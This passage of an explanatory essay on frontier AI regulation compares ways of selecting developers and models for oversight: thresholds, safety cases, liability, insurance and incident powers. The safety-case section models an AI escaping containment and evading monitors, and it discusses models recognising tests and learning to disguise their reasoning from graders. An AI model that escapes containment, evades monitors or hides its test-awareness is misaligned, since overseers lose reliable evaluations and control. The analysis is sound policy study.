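A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending between several companies. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious among so few frontier developers. Reclassified costs may be harder to spot. A company that spends $1.1 billion could get below a $1 billion threshold by recording $150 million of experiments as customer support. A revenue threshold could miss a well-funded laboratory that builds a powerful model before selling anything.

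The more serious problem is that a company that spends too little to be covered by the rules could develop a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if such models become common. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because the newest risks would probably appear at those companies first.

### Duties to manage risk

Once a law has identified a developer, it can require the company to look for risks, decide how to handle them and document what it did. The EU Code and California's SB 53 already use such duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match both. The proxy is the quality of the procedure, which an inspector can examine even when nobody knows what a test's pass mark should be.

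A company can follow a procedure perfectly and still make a reckless decision. It might record a serious risk, hold the required meeting and release the model unchanged. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

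An industry body could set a common standard for what is adequate. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, discusses a body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise and update its rules faster than a legislature. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that it would write stifling rules. The article argues that careful design can limit both dangers, but the choice of who votes on the rules would matter at least as much as their content.

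### Safety cases

A safety case requires the developer to show why its precautions are enough. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing models as well as releasing them.

A safety case puts the burden of argument on the developer, who has to explain why the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. A reviewer can refuse permission without proving that the model is dangerous, whereas under a rule based on dangerous test scores, an inconclusive result may leave the developer free to proceed. A safety case also lets the developer use evidence appropriate to its model instead of taking a standard test that may not suit it. The drawback is that it delays harmless models whose developers can't yet make a convincing argument.

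On 28 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, OpenAI called for developers to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. But it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

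A safety case for such a run might argue that the model can't reach the internet and that, if it did, monitors would stop it before it caused harm. Suppose tests suggest that containment would fail against 1 in 20 serious escape attempts and that monitors would miss 1 in 10 escapes. If the failures are independent, 1 attempt in 200 would succeed. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If the monitors missed half of the escapes, 1 attempt in 40 would succeed. A reviewer therefore has to examine whether the failures are independent, as well as each test result.

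Safety cases that use test results as evidence also have the tests' weaknesses. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold makes the safety case depend on a measured rate staying below a limit. If developers trained a model to stop mentioning that it was being tested, the measured rate would fall even if the model still recognised the tests. The guidelines try to prevent a similar problem by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that it doesn't learn to disguise that reasoning.

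The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and evaluates both models and safeguards before moving to each new stage. This is a stronger commitment than a general promise to be careful, but OpenAI still decides whether its own safety cases are good enough.

A safety case uses how convincing reviewers find the argument as a proxy for safety. A developer can distort this proxy by leaving out unfavorable evidence, choosing sympathetic reviewers or writing a document too long to check. The developer can also define the intended use so narrowly that the argument is sound but doesn't apply to how customers will use the system. Independent audits would help, provided the auditors could run their own tests and reject the case.

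### Liability, insurance and incidents

Another alternative is liability, which makes a developer pay for damage it has caused, usually after a court finds that it failed to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into California law and let the attorney general seek damages for disasters involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. This would have given developers a reason to prevent any harm they could foresee, including harm that no official had thought to test for.

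Liability depends on harm that someone can prove and trace to the developer. A company can reduce what it might have to pay by keeping poor records, blaming the user or putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. Even an honest company may have too little money to cover the damage. Suppose a firm worth $50 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $500,000. A $5 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million in expected harm but save the firm only $250,000, so the firm has little financial reason to take it.

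Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. If the firm must carry $2 billion of cover, a premium that reflects the risk would be at least $20 million. The precaution would cut the premium by $10 million and pay for itself. However, the insurer has to recognise that the precaution works, and it has no long record of AI disasters to base prices on. It would probably rely on audits and tests, so developers would want good scores to lower their premiums. Small developers of harmless models might not be able to afford the cover.

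*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Dean Ball's plan for a different link between liability and standards. Competing private bodies, licensed by the government, would set safety standards for developers. A developer that chose to meet them would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This protection could persuade companies to join voluntarily, but a standard-setter that earned fees from developers would have a reason to be lenient. If its standards were too weak, victims could lose their right to compensation without gaining much safety.

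Incident-triggered powers let officials investigate or restrict a model after a specified event, such as an unauthorised attack on another company's computers. OpenAI took a similar step voluntarily in August when it paused a training run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. A real event is often more persuasive than a test because nobody can dismiss it as artificial.

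These powers depend on companies noticing and reporting incidents. Suppose each minor incident has a one in five chance of being reported, independently of the others. If ten minor incidents come before a disaster, there is an 89% chance that officials will hear of at least one. If only two do, the chance is 36%. A company that expects a report to stop its business also has a reason to monitor less closely or describe an incident as a routine fault.

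Compensation and later corrections may be enough for ordinary accidents, but they can't reverse a deadly pandemic or recall a model whose weights are on thousands of computers. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue the developer. The threat of liability can still encourage a developer to be careful beforehand, but only if it takes the danger seriously and could afford to pay for the damage.

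### A cheap, capable model from a small firm

A hypothetical firm has 40 employees, $60 million in annual research spending and no revenue. It rents about 1,300 H100s for 90 days and trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, as many as DeepSeek-R1 needed. With good elicitation, the model completes 70 of the 100 cyber tasks used in earlier examples, above the legal trigger of 50. The firm plans to publish the weights.

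Such a case is plausible. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability is likely to become widely available in less than a year.

| Rule | Does it catch the model? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 | No | Training was too cheap |
| MIRI's cap of 10^24 | Yes, before training | Also bans harmless models of the same size |
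| $1 billion research-spending trigger | No | The firm is too small |
| Process duty or safety case | Only if it covers small firms | The law needs another way to decide who must comply |
| Liability | Only after harm | The firm can't pay for a disaster |
| Compulsory insurance | Only if it covers small firms | The insurer has to recognise the danger |
| Incident-triggered power | Only after an incident | Nobody can recall the weights |
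| Capability trigger of 50 tasks | Yes, if someone tests the model well | The firm may not have looked |

The treaty cap is the only rule in the table that reliably stops this model in advance, but it would also stop a harmless model trained with as many operations. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a firm could train an equally capable model two years later with about 4.4 × 10^23 operations. That run would be below the ban's threshold but still need the inspectors' approval.

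The capability trigger measures the right thing, but someone must first know that the model is worth testing. The EU's power to classify a model below its compute threshold has the same limitation. Officials could act on an alert from the scientific panel, but the panel might not notice a small firm's unreleased model.

### When one proxy selects and another decides

A combined scheme can use a cheap measure to select models for a more expensive evaluation. Suppose ten dangerous models appear each year, and a low compute threshold selects 200 models, including nine of the dangerous ones. If a full evaluation costs $500,000 per model and detects 90% of dangerous models, testing all 200 would cost $100 million and catch about eight of the ten.

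The regulator could first give every selected model a $20,000 automated test and send 30 models on for full evaluation. That would cut the cost to $19 million. If the automated test also detected 90% of dangerous models and its errors were independent of the later ones, the scheme would catch about seven dangerous models. Each extra stage that a model must reach before officials can act saves money but adds a point at which a dangerous model can be missed.

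If meeting any one of several criteria were enough to require testing, fewer models would escape it. A model could qualify because of its training computation, its developer's spending, a credible warning from an employee or a high score in a public test. A small firm's model would escape the spending rule but might meet another criterion. Cloud companies could also report customers who rent more than a certain number of chips. More criteria would cause more false alarms, which is tolerable if the first consequence is a cheap test but not if it is a ban.

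Some proposals already combine proxies. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors monitor training runs selected by the amount of computation they use, and the coalition can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that training a single model with more than 10^26 operations could bring all of a company's activities under regulation. This would still miss the 40-person firm, but it would cover small models from large developers, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold.

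Selecting developers by computation or spending also removes the incentive to avoid testing, because selected developers have to test regardless of what they expect to find. They can still test badly, so a low score shouldn't be enough to clear a selected model. The developer could be required to explain its elicitation and safeguards in a safety case, and an independent evaluator could repeat the most important tests.

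Which proxy officials should rely on also depends on whether the developer's next step can be undone. If the small firm offered its model only through its own servers, officials could allow a limited release, require insurance and withdraw access after the first serious incident. Once the firm publishes the weights, officials can no longer withdraw access, so the test and the safety case have to come before publication.
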